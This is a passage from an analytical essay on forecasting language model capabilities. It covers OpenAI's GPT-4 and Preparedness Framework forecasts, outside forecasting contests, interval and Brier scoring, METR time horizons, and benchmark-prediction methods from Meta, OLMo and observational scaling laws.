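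The last row of the table matters because engineers usually intervene in large runs. OpenAI's launch announcement describes the GPT-4 run as "unprecedentedly stable" by the company's standards. But Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (2025) that developing any of its large models often involves stopping the run, working out what is happening and restarting, and that OpenAI had done this with GPT-4. If engineers use the forecast to decide when a run needs repair, the final loss is no longer an independent test of the forecast, because they have been adjusting the run to match it.

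None of this suggests that OpenAI made up the forecasts. It disclosed that its forecast missed on the easiest problems and that it had excluded the 15 hardest, both of which it could have left out to impress readers. It also had a financial interest in forecasting the loss accurately. The loss result is probably about as good as OpenAI says, because the formula was already established. The programming result is weaker evidence, because OpenAI chose which group of problems to plot and gave only a vague date for the forecast.

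### What became of the plan

OpenAI planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" for later models. This would have moved the deadline for forecasts from the end of the run to its start and extended them well beyond programming. OpenAI hoped the practice would become a common goal in the field. But it never said it would publish the forecasts or share them with anyone outside the company, so it could have carried out the plan without outsiders noticing. In the launch announcement, OpenAI says that predicting abilities gets far too little attention and promises better methods for telling society what to expect, but doesn't mention registration.

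Later that year, OpenAI turned to forecasting dangers. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, written in October 2023 for a summit hosted by the British government, describes the company's safety practices. Under transparency, it lists system cards, which report a new model's risks and test results. It does not list registered predictions. It also notes that abilities can rise dramatically without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. This is a problem for any forecast that depends on compute alone.

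Two months later, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks in which forecasts, as well as measured risks, can trigger restrictions. If OpenAI reached, or expected to reach, a "high" level of risk in an area such as cybersecurity, it would have to tighten security and hold back the model until safeguards had lowered the risk. If it expected a "critical" level, it could not develop the model further without sufficient safeguards. In one hypothetical case, staff discover a better way of prompting models, redo their forecast and conclude that a model still in training will reach the critical level within six months. The company then stops training it until the safeguards are ready.

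The team responsible for these forecasts would report monthly to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and its board. OpenAI promised outside audits of its test results, but it did not promise to have its forecasts audited or to publish them. That is a weakness, because a company has a reason to underestimate a risk when a high estimate would delay its product. Comparing dated forecasts with the results would reveal a pattern of low estimates, but only insiders would have the forecasts.

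In *Predictable Scaling and Infrastructure*, an August 2024 OpenAI talk to chip designers, Cai (2024) showed the two GPT-4 forecasts again and argued that predictable returns justify a rapid expansion of training compute. The slides contain no newer forecast, although the GPT-4 results were by then almost a year and a half old.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a natural occasion for a registered prediction. It was the company's largest model so far and a deliberate test of whether more pretraining still improved performance. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI makes projections from all its earlier models and that GPT-4.5 had performed as projected. He gave no figures, but he explained that OpenAI chose the name because the model's performance matched what the trend implied for a "4.5". The version number is therefore almost the only public evidence of the forecast. In the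 system card, OpenAI (2025) describes testing for dangerous abilities throughout training. It compares the scores with those of earlier models but gives no advance forecast in its account of the training or its main safety tests. METR, which tested an early version of the model, warned in the same document that tests on a finished model support only limited assurances about safety.

OpenAI evidently kept forecasting, but in private. The speakers quoted in *GPT 4.5* still treat predictable loss as a defining feature of the GPT series. They also say that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways", which is much vaguer than a prediction of particular abilities made before training starts.

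In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its rules on catastrophic risk with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the old version was better on forecasting, which the new one hardly mentions. It also criticizes OpenAI for treating any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do, when safety decisions require an upper limit. A forecast with a range could help, since the top of the range would be a rough estimate of the worst case.

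These documents run only to the spring of 2025, so they don't show whether OpenAI registered predictions for GPT-5 or any later model. They also don't explain its silence after GPT-4. One plausible reason is that a detailed forecast could reveal to competitors how efficient a new recipe is. Another is that the method may have been hard to extend to other abilities. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues' *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because a forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. HumanEval, by contrast, has no list of wrong answers to choose from.

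OpenAI also changed how it improved its models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI prioritized post-training, where extra compute was bringing larger gains. OpenAI had based its GPT-4 forecasts on a series of models that differed mainly in scale. To forecast GPT-5 in the same way, it would have needed a second series of small models to estimate what the extra post-training would add.

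## 2021 to 2026: outside forecasters, and how a prediction is scored

OpenAI published too little about its GPT-4 forecasts for anyone outside the company to score them. In the same years, people outside the AI companies publicly posted their own forecasts, mostly of benchmark scores, with dates and numbers. Anyone can compare those forecasts with the results, although there are several ways to measure how far off a forecast was.

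### How large is an error of 0.2 percent?

Suppose a developer predicts a loss of 2.250 for a large run, close to what the Marin team predicted for its own run in 2026, and the run ends at 2.2455. The absolute error is 0.0045 with natural logarithms, and would be 0.0065 with logarithms to base 2. Dividing by the predicted loss gives a relative error of 0.2 percent, which sounds excellent and is the same in any units.

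The forecast looks less impressive once the irreducible loss is subtracted. If the irreducible loss is 1.70, the developer predicted a reducible loss of 0.550 and got 0.5455. The error is about 0.8 percent of the reducible loss, which is the part that was hard to predict.

The basic scaling law also converts the error into compute. With an exponent k of 0.05, the conversion is

(0.550/0.5455)^(1/0.05) ≈ 1.18

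So the run did as well as the developer expected from a run with 18 percent more compute. If the run cost $100 million, that extra compute would have cost roughly $18 million.

The conversion is sensitive to the fitted constants. With an irreducible loss of 1.90 instead of 1.70, the same miss is equivalent to about 30 percent of compute. With 1.70 and an exponent of 0.15, it is equivalent to less than 6 percent. A developer who wants others to judge the error should therefore publish the constants with the forecast. Coming this close also takes some luck, because random starting values can cause variation of up to 4 percent, twenty times the error in this example.

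### Scoring a range

An 80 percent interval should contain the result 80 percent of the time. Checking this property, called coverage, takes many forecasts, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will miss one time in five on average. Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster could reach 80 percent by giving a range so wide that it is almost certain to contain the result four times out of five, and a range almost certain to miss it the fifth time.

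A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to do this, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For yes-or-no questions, a common choice is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

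For a range from l to u, the equivalent is the interval score:

S = (u − l) + (2/α)d

Here d is the distance by which the result falls outside the range (zero if it falls inside), and α is the probability the forecaster assigns to results outside the range, so 0.2 for an 80 percent interval. Lower scores are again better. Raising the upper end slightly always adds the amount of the increase to the score, but subtracts 2/α times that amount whenever the result lies above the range. These two effects balance on average when the chance of a result above the range is α/2, and the same reasoning applies to the lower end. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by giving the 80 percent interval that they believe leaves a 10 percent chance on each side.

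In the example, one forecaster might have given a range of 2.24 to 2.26 and another 2.15 to 2.35. Both ranges contain 2.2455, but the first scores 0.02 and the second 0.20. If the run had ended at 2.29, the first forecaster would have scored 0.02 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.32, which is worse than the second forecaster's 0.20.

A forecast's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. A common measure of skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error of a naive baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. But almost any curve will beat "no change" when the loss is falling quickly, so a fairer test for an elaborate forecast of a training run is whether it beats the simplest scaling law fitted to the same small models.

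### Does a better result count as a hit?

The loss in the example was 0.0045 below the prediction, which is as large a forecasting error as 0.0045 above it, though a developer might announce it as a success. The recipe may have scaled better than the small models suggested, or some of the test text may have leaked into the training data. For anyone worried about dangerous abilities, underestimating a model's capability is a worse error than overestimating it. Giving developers credit for beating their forecasts would also give them a reason to make pessimistic ones.

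A developer can instead register a one-sided claim, such as "the loss will be no higher than 2.250". Results of 2.2455 and 1.9 would both count as hits, so the claim is much weaker than a range.

### A contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, began paying for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question. Two of the benchmarks tested computer vision. The others were MMLU, the set of exam-like questions, and MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that require free-form answers.

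In the first year, the forecasters expected a score of 12.7 percent on MATH and the result was 50.3 percent, a miss of 38 points. The best earlier score had been about 7 percent, so a forecast of no progress would have missed by 43 points, which gives the forecasters a skill of about 0.13. The whole jump came from Google's Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text. The MMLU result was also far above what most forecasters thought likely.

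Hypermind's form may have been partly to blame for the forecasters' errors. One forecaster commented on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* that the form sometimes limited how wide a forecast could be. This forecaster gave a 40 percent chance that a wider range would have rescued their MMLU forecast, but was fairly sure that the MATH result would have surprised them anyway.

Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts on July 17, 2022. A year later the best scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, close to the middle. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks and could read Steinhardt's reasoning, but the MMLU result still fell far outside their range, though they did better on MATH. Steinhardt acknowledged that two questions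 are too few to establish anyone's coverage.

Steinhardt also checked whether the forecasts had been right for the right reasons. The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 with further training. By Steinhardt's estimate, about 11 points of the gain came from GPT-4's size, training data and better use of compute, and another 8 from teaching the model to write its solutions step by step in a fixed format. The original reasoning included most of these factors but left out the fact that larger models usually get more training data too. It also left out the possibility that a new record-holder could be worse than the last one in some respect, such as being trained on less mathematical text. A scoring rule can't detect these gaps because the score is calculated only from the forecast and the outcome.

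In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran another tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other topics, predicted scores on the same benchmarks. The questions were about 2024 and 2030, so in 2023 Steinhardt could mostly only compare the predictions with newer ones from Metaculus. Forecasters there gave a 50 percent chance that the 2024 MMLU score would pass a level that the superforecasters had given a 5 percent chance of passing. They gave a 30 percent chance for the level that the AI experts had put at 5 percent. This suggests that both groups' ranges were too narrow, though the actual 2024 scores were not yet known. On MATH, the superforecasters had initially given only a 5 percent chance of a score above 55 percent in 2024, and the 2023 score was already well above that. They had apparently not accounted for Minerva, and they raised their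 forecast later in the tournament.

GPT-4, which would set the MMLU record, finished training in August 2022 and was almost complete when Steinhardt made the MMLU forecast. The forecast was still honest, because Steinhardt used no inside information. But one participant in the Hypermind contest later wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. An outsider's forecast of a secret model can be a fair test even after the run is over, provided the forecaster has no access to anyone who knows the result.

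### Predicting GPT-4 from public information

Shortly before GPT-4's release, McAleese's *GPT-4 Predictions* (2023) tried to work out its abilities from what was publicly known. McAleese had none of OpenAI's small models to extrapolate from, so the forecast was a chain of estimates:

- **Compute.** OpenAI would use 2,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months. That gave a middle estimate of 5.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, about 18 times GPT-3's compute.
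- **Size and data.** DeepMind's scaling laws then suggested roughly 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens.
- **Loss.** DeepMind's formula from the Chinchilla paper gave a loss of 1.87 for such a model.
- **Benchmark score.** A straight line through the losses and MMLU scores of earlier models gave 78.9 percent.

GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. McAleese reported an error of about 8 percent and considered the forecast fairly accurate. A commenter objected that the forecast implied about 21 wrong answers in every hundred, about 50 percent more than the 14 GPT-4 gave. The objection is a good one, because relative error in the score makes almost any forecast look accurate near the top of a scale. A forecast of 91 percent for a model that scores 99 percent is off by 8 percent, but it predicts nine times as many mistakes as the model makes.

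The error seems to have come mainly from the compute estimate. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, four times McAleese's figure. According to the table in McAleese's post, the best use of nearly that much compute would be to train a model with 280 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. For that model, the same formula gives a loss of 1.83, and the same straight line gives an MMLU score of about 87 percent, which is almost exactly right.

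That agreement was partly luck. The line is based on only five models, and two of them, GPT-3 and Gopher, have nearly the same estimated loss but MMLU scores 16 points apart. The line also reaches 100 percent at a loss of about 1.77, while the formula puts the irreducible loss at 1.69, so it must fail for models with low enough loss. Still, the case shows that an outsider's forecast can depend heavily on guessing how much a company will spend.

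### Forecasts for a level of compute

Forecasters can avoid that guess by predicting the score for a given amount of compute without predicting when anyone will use it. David Owen did this in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). Owen collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 families, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. Because some developers train small models for longer than is efficient, Owen converted each model's compute into the amount that an ideally proportioned model would need to reach the same loss. Owen then fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores.

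Owen then backtested the method. For overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, the average error was 6 percentage points when the method extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew with larger increases. Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10 percent, but a few, especially multiple-choice tasks, had much larger ones. The curves still did better on average than a baseline that used each task's average score. But the method can't predict a steep rise from flat scores alone.

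Owen also forecast that, if trends continued, BIG-Bench scores would pass 80 percent, which Owen treats as human level, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOPs of converted compute, and gave about a 90 percent chance that they would pass it by 5 × 10^26. Tying the forecast to compute avoids guessing anyone's budget, but makes it awkward to score, because outsiders first have to estimate the compute for models such as GPT-4.

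### Forecasts for a date

A forecast for a date is easier to settle, because anyone can look up the best published score on that day. But while a developer forecasting a particular run already knows the recipe and the compute, someone forecasting the best score in January 2026 has to guess how much companies will spend by then, how far their methods will improve, and whether they will release the model and publish the score in time.

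Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a model's release date to stand in for both spending and better methods. The paper came out of a project with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and it forecasts how well agents would perform at the start of 2026. (An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and work through a task in many steps.) The authors compared six methods on 38 existing models. They chose one that goes from the release date to a chess-style rating, based on people's preferences between models' answers, and from the rating to a benchmark score:

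rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

Here σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and c, d, e and f are fitted constants. In backtests on the best models of each period, the typical error (root mean square) was 9.5 percentage points. Replacing the date with training compute roughly doubled the error to 19.7 points, presumably because compute doesn't capture improvements in method. A version that replaced the rating with a general ability score derived from many benchmarks, a simple capability index, had a slightly lower error than the original, at 8.2 points, but the authors lacked the benchmark results to use it for the newest models. Some of the backtests had a horizon of only two months, compared with eleven for the real forecast.

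The forecasts covered three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, where a score of 1 marks the level of human experts. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench each had two forecasts, one for a simple agent and one for the best agent anyone had built.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people who answered a public survey. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports a leaderboard for simple agents, where every model gets only a command line. The last column of the table compares Pimpale and colleagues' forecast errors with those of a forecaster who expected no change.

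| | Earlier score | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 62.2% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | about 33% | 54% | not asked | 76.8% | 0.48 |
| Cybench, best agent | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% | 0.66 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.23 |

All four forecasts beat the assumption of no change, but three were well below the result. Some of the authors had expected this. In its summary of the paper, Apollo Research warned that nearly all the models in the fit had improved through pretraining, while companies were starting to get large gains from reinforcement learning and from giving models more time to think. The survey respondents did far better on RE-Bench and slightly worse on the other two. The RE-Bench comparison is less certain because the result covers only five of the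 seven tasks.

The largest surprise was how little the agent software mattered. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agent to beat a simple one by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. The actual gap was about 4 points, with both agents using Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models could do much of what developers had previously built into the surrounding software.

The skill figures also depend on which starting score is used. Epoch AI lists 71.7 percent, by OpenAI's o3, as the best SWE-bench result at the time of the survey, and starting from that score would cut the skill in the first row from 0.67 to 0.34. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), an interim review of the same survey, excludes that score because it counted the best of five attempts. Human engineers can't usually submit five repairs and have someone pick the one that works.

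Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach certain levels. They expected the best agents to pass 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. This was very accurate, since insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9 percent in April. They expected simple agents to pass 90 percent in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent with a simple agent by September 2026, at least sixteen months early. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach the human expert level around December 2026. This happened about a year sooner, within a wide 95 percent interval that ran from August 2025 to May 2033. With time in months, the RE-Bench forecast has an interval score of 93, where lower is better, compared with 23 for the best-agent forecast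 on SWE-bench.

An accurate forecast for a date can hide errors that cancel out. If companies spend less than expected but find better methods, models may still reach the predicted score on time. Such a forecast is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the result of a particular run. Forecasts for a date can also miss for reasons unrelated to ability. Many survey respondents expected companies to be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores, since these could draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the median forecast was 20 points too low. However, a forecast for a date can still be scored if a company cancels a run.

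### When the result is also uncertain

METR forecasts the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has an even chance of success. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. Results from more recent models suggested a doubling every four months.

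At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. From there, the slower trend implies about 1 hour 25 minutes for August 2025 and the faster one just over 2 hours. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, at the upper edge of the range the two trends imply. The next model that OpenAI asked METR to assess, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached 2 hours 42 minutes in November. METR notes that this fell between the two trends and within the 95 percent interval of both. The measurement had an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the result could hardly show which trend was right.

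For its safety assessment, METR wanted to know whether a model could become dangerous within six months, so it needed an upper limit more than a best guess. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of growth rates and starting points, extrapolated each one, and took the 97.5th percentile at every future date. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI already had similar models in internal use before the release. This gave a one-sided forecast, with a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR made the forecast conditional on no exceptional breakthrough or particularly large increase in compute, but it defined neither, so those conditions could excuse almost any miss. METR also cautioned that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

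The measurements used to score forecasts have also changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new set of 228 tasks, up from 170, and the new set changed the estimates for earlier models. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Anyone forecasting time horizons therefore has to specify the version of the task set and what happens if METR revises its figures.

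Even recent forecasts have quickly fallen behind. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its author made a forecast for the whole year in mid-January and considered it clearly too low by early March. Since May, METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If one forecaster predicted 20 hours and another predicted 40, METR could not use those tasks to tell which was closer.

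## 2024 to 2026: from predicting loss to predicting benchmark scores

A developer forecasting its own model knows the recipe and the budget, which outside forecasters have to guess. But after GPT-4, developers lacked a reliable way to predict the test scores people care about from compute, since OpenAI's formula covered only programming problems that small models sometimes solved. From 2024, several research groups published methods for doing this, mostly for multiple-choice tests, and tried nearly all of these methods on models whose scores already existed.

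### From compute to a score in two steps

Meta's forecast for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, set the pattern for much of this work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used a two-step forecast to predict the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions from school tests.

First, Meta related compute to the loss on the text of the correct answer, adjusted for length. This loss can fall steadily even while a small model picks the right option no more often than chance. Meta trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs. For each budget it looked for the model size with the lowest loss on ordinary held-out text, as DeepMind had done for Chinchilla. It then fitted a straight line relating compute to the best models' loss on the correct ARC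 answers, and extended the line to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs of the planned run.

Second, Meta related that loss to accuracy, a hard metric, which counts only right and wrong answers. It used an S-shaped curve for this. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, adopted the same approach and write the curve as

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

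Here L is the loss on the correct answers. As L falls, accuracy rises towards b. The constant a is negative, and a + b is the accuracy of a model that only guesses. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between these two levels, and k sets how steeply the curve rises there.

Small models cover only the lower part of such a curve, so they give little evidence of its shape near the top. Meta therefore added its older Llama 2 models to the second step. These models had a different tokenizer and different training data, so Meta had to assume that a given loss on the answers leads to the same accuracy for both sets of models. The largest Llama 2 model had also used far more compute than the small models, so the second step extrapolated to the new model's compute by a factor of less than 50, compared with about 3,800 for the first.

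Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says it only slightly underestimated the final score, but doesn't give the size of the error. The benchmark may have made an accurate forecast easier. The released model, after post-training, answers 96.9 percent of ARC Challenge questions correctly. If the pretrained model was also near the top of the curve, where the curve is almost flat, even a sizeable error in the predicted loss would have changed the predicted score very little.

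Meta says the method can predict the score before pretraining starts, and that it used similar forecasts to choose its mix of training data. But it published the forecast together with the result and mentions no dated record, so the forecast was not registered. Meta also shows the method on only one of the many benchmarks it reports, ARC Challenge, so readers can't tell whether that benchmark was typical.

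### A ladder of sixteen small models

Bhagia and colleagues tested the two-step forecast more openly, on eight benchmarks. They predicted the scores of two models from OLMo 2, an openly documented family. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. To make the forecasts, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, one for each combination of four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters) and four amounts of training data (20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter). The whole ladder used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 3.2 percent of the compute used for the 7B model and 1.3 percent of that used for the 13B model. Its largest run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, so the forecasts extrapolated in compute by factors of about 80 and 200.

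For the first step they replaced Meta's straight line with DeepMind's formula for loss, which has separate terms for model size N and training tokens D. They needed both because the targets had far more text for their size than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests, and compute alone can't distinguish such a model from a larger one trained on less text. For MMLU, the fitted formula is

L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

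with the loss in bits per byte of answer text, a unit that makes models with different tokenizers easier to compare. For the 7B target this gives a loss of about 0.75. The constants of the second step are a = −0.74, b = 1.00, k = 4.83 and L₀ = 0.62, so a model that guesses scores 26 percent and one with a loss of 0.75 scores about 51 percent. The constants printed here are rounded. With the exact ones, the forecast was within 0.6 percentage points of the actual score, which was about 49 percent. Near that score, an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the predicted accuracy by about 0.8 points.

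To fit the second step, Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 versions of the small models saved during training. They also added an invented data point with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100 percent, because some tasks were so hard for the small models that the curve would otherwise have had no clear upper end. The table gives the error of the complete forecast for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Error for 7B (points) | Error for 13B (points) |
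|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation of a scene | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | School science, easier questions | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
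| ARC Challenge | School science, harder questions | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. Part of the error on OpenBookQA could be chance, because a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. On ARC Challenge the standard error is only about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain a miss of 10 or 11 points. This was the worst result, and it came on the benchmark that Meta had chosen to show. The forecast was too low, as in Meta's case.

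ARC Challenge also shows how errors in the two steps can add up. For the 7B target, the predicted loss was off by 7.0 percent. When the researchers put the true loss into the second step, the predicted accuracy was still off by 7.6 percent. With both steps combined, the predicted accuracy was off by 16.9 percent. On CommonsenseQA, an error of 11.7 percent in the loss led to an error of only 4.2 percent in accuracy, because the curve for that task is much less steep.

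Bhagia and colleagues also tried other soft metrics. One was the loss on general web text, which cut the ARC Challenge errors to 0.9 and 2.5 points and the average error to roughly 2 points for the smaller target and 3 for the larger. But it did worse on five of the eight tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The researchers recommend the loss on the correct answers, mainly because they put more trust in the benchmarks with the most questions. This choice is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results. They also left two noisy benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, out of the main eight. The forecast would have missed by only 1.8 percent on BoolQ and by 8.9 percent on Winogrande. Someone registering a forecast would have had to choose one soft metric and one list of benchmarks before seeing any of these results.

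Bhagia and colleagues suggest identifying unreliable forecasts in advance by measuring how much the loss on a task fluctuates near the end of a small model's training. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7B target. Its correlation with the error of the complete forecast was only about 0.3, so a small fluctuation is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate. For example, the loss on ARC Challenge fluctuated less than average, but its forecast had the largest error.

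The ladder's usefulness also depends on the question format. In all the results so far, the model's answer was the option whose text had the lowest loss. In the more familiar format, the model is given all the options and replies with a letter. Models with fewer than several billion parameters tend to score around chance in this format, which made the ladder useless for the second step. Bhagia and colleagues therefore had to fit that step to data from the target models, using the first half of the 7B run and the first quarter of the 13B run. The errors on MMLU were then only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but a developer could not have made such a forecast before training, or even early in the run.

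The researchers also applied the same ladder to a model with 32 billion parameters, an extrapolation factor of about 590. The forecasts were within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, though the errors were larger overall. Forecasts also got worse when the ladder used less compute. With 0.1 percent of the 7B target's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3 to about 12 percent. All of these tests are backtests, because the researchers compared the ladder's predictions with the scores of models that OLMo's developers had already trained. They report no dated forecast.

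### One law for many families of models

Most outsiders can't afford to train even a small ladder of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses existing public models instead. This is difficult because model families can differ widely in ability at the same training compute. In the paper's data, models trained with between 7 × 10^22 and 11 × 10^22 FLOPs score from 27 percent (OPT-66B) to 64 percent (Yi-6B) on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. Compute alone therefore gives only a wide range of possible scores, and a forecaster has to know the training recipe to predict where in that range a model will fall.

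Ruan and colleagues get around this by replacing compute with measured ability. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then reduced each model's scores to three numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation. These three numbers account for about 97 percent of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80 percent. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the scores, while the second emphasises reasoning and the third programming.

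Within a single family, the first number rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. But Ruan and colleagues assume that two models with the same three numbers will do equally well on a new task, whichever families they belong to. For most tasks their law is then

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where S₁ to S₃ are the three ability numbers, σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and the other constants are fitted for each task. To make the results easier to read, they convert a model's ability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

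One of their tasks is to unscramble the letters of a word, an ability that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. If p is the accuracy and C the equivalent Llama 2 compute in units of 10^21 FLOPs, the fitted law is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.00 log₁₀(C) − 6.11

For the smallest Llama 2 model, C is 84 and the predicted accuracy is about 9 percent. For the largest, C is 840 and the predicted accuracy is 43 percent. Another tenfold increase in C would raise it to 85 percent. Someone who tested models at only these three values of C would see something like a jump, but with dozens of models in between, the rise would look like a steep, smooth curve.

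In a backtest, the researchers fitted such laws to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones, with up to 75 times as much. The forecasts were clearly better than those based on compute alone. On arithmetic tasks, many of the fitted models already had nearly perfect scores, which made the test too easy, so the researchers lowered the compute limit for those tasks to a quarter of the original. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on standard benchmarks, using a law fitted to weaker models. That forecast was accurate too, but how far it extrapolated in compute is unknown because OpenAI keeps GPT-4's compute secret. When the researchers held out a larger share of the models on one of the agent benchmarks, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

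Ruan and colleagues also registered their predictions, which almost no one else working on these methods did. In the first version of their paper, in May 2024, they published the fitted formulas with all the constants and promised to check them against new models four months later. By September 1 they had collected 20 new models from eight families. The largest was Llama 3.1 405B, the model in Meta's forecast. Its training used about 450 times the compute of the largest models in the fit, or 1,800 times in the fit for the arithmetic tasks.

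The registered formulas predicted performance well on the four tasks in the main test of emergent abilities: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. A second set of forecasts, of how much models gain from better prompting, was less accurate. The researchers call these forecasts reasonable overall but say those for plain prompting, in which the model does not write out its reasoning, were "a bit off". The plain-prompting forecasts were still more accurate than forecasts based on compute.

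In the same appendix, they report good results on three harder benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. They fitted the laws for these benchmarks only when they revised the paper, and they chose ones on which at least some existing models already did fairly well. These results are therefore backtests, although they appear under a heading about preregistration.

The prediction was registered, but it covers less than a forecast of a training run would. To get a number for Llama 3.1, a forecaster had to put the finished model's scores on the standard benchmarks into the formula, so nobody could have used it to predict the model's abilities before Meta trained it. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't apply directly to decisions about pretraining and don't account for test questions that leak into a model's training data. A developer could in principle make a forecast before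 training by extrapolating the three ability numbers from its own smaller models. That would be a two-step forecast with ability as the soft metric, and error in the first step would again affect the second.

### Straight from compute to accuracy

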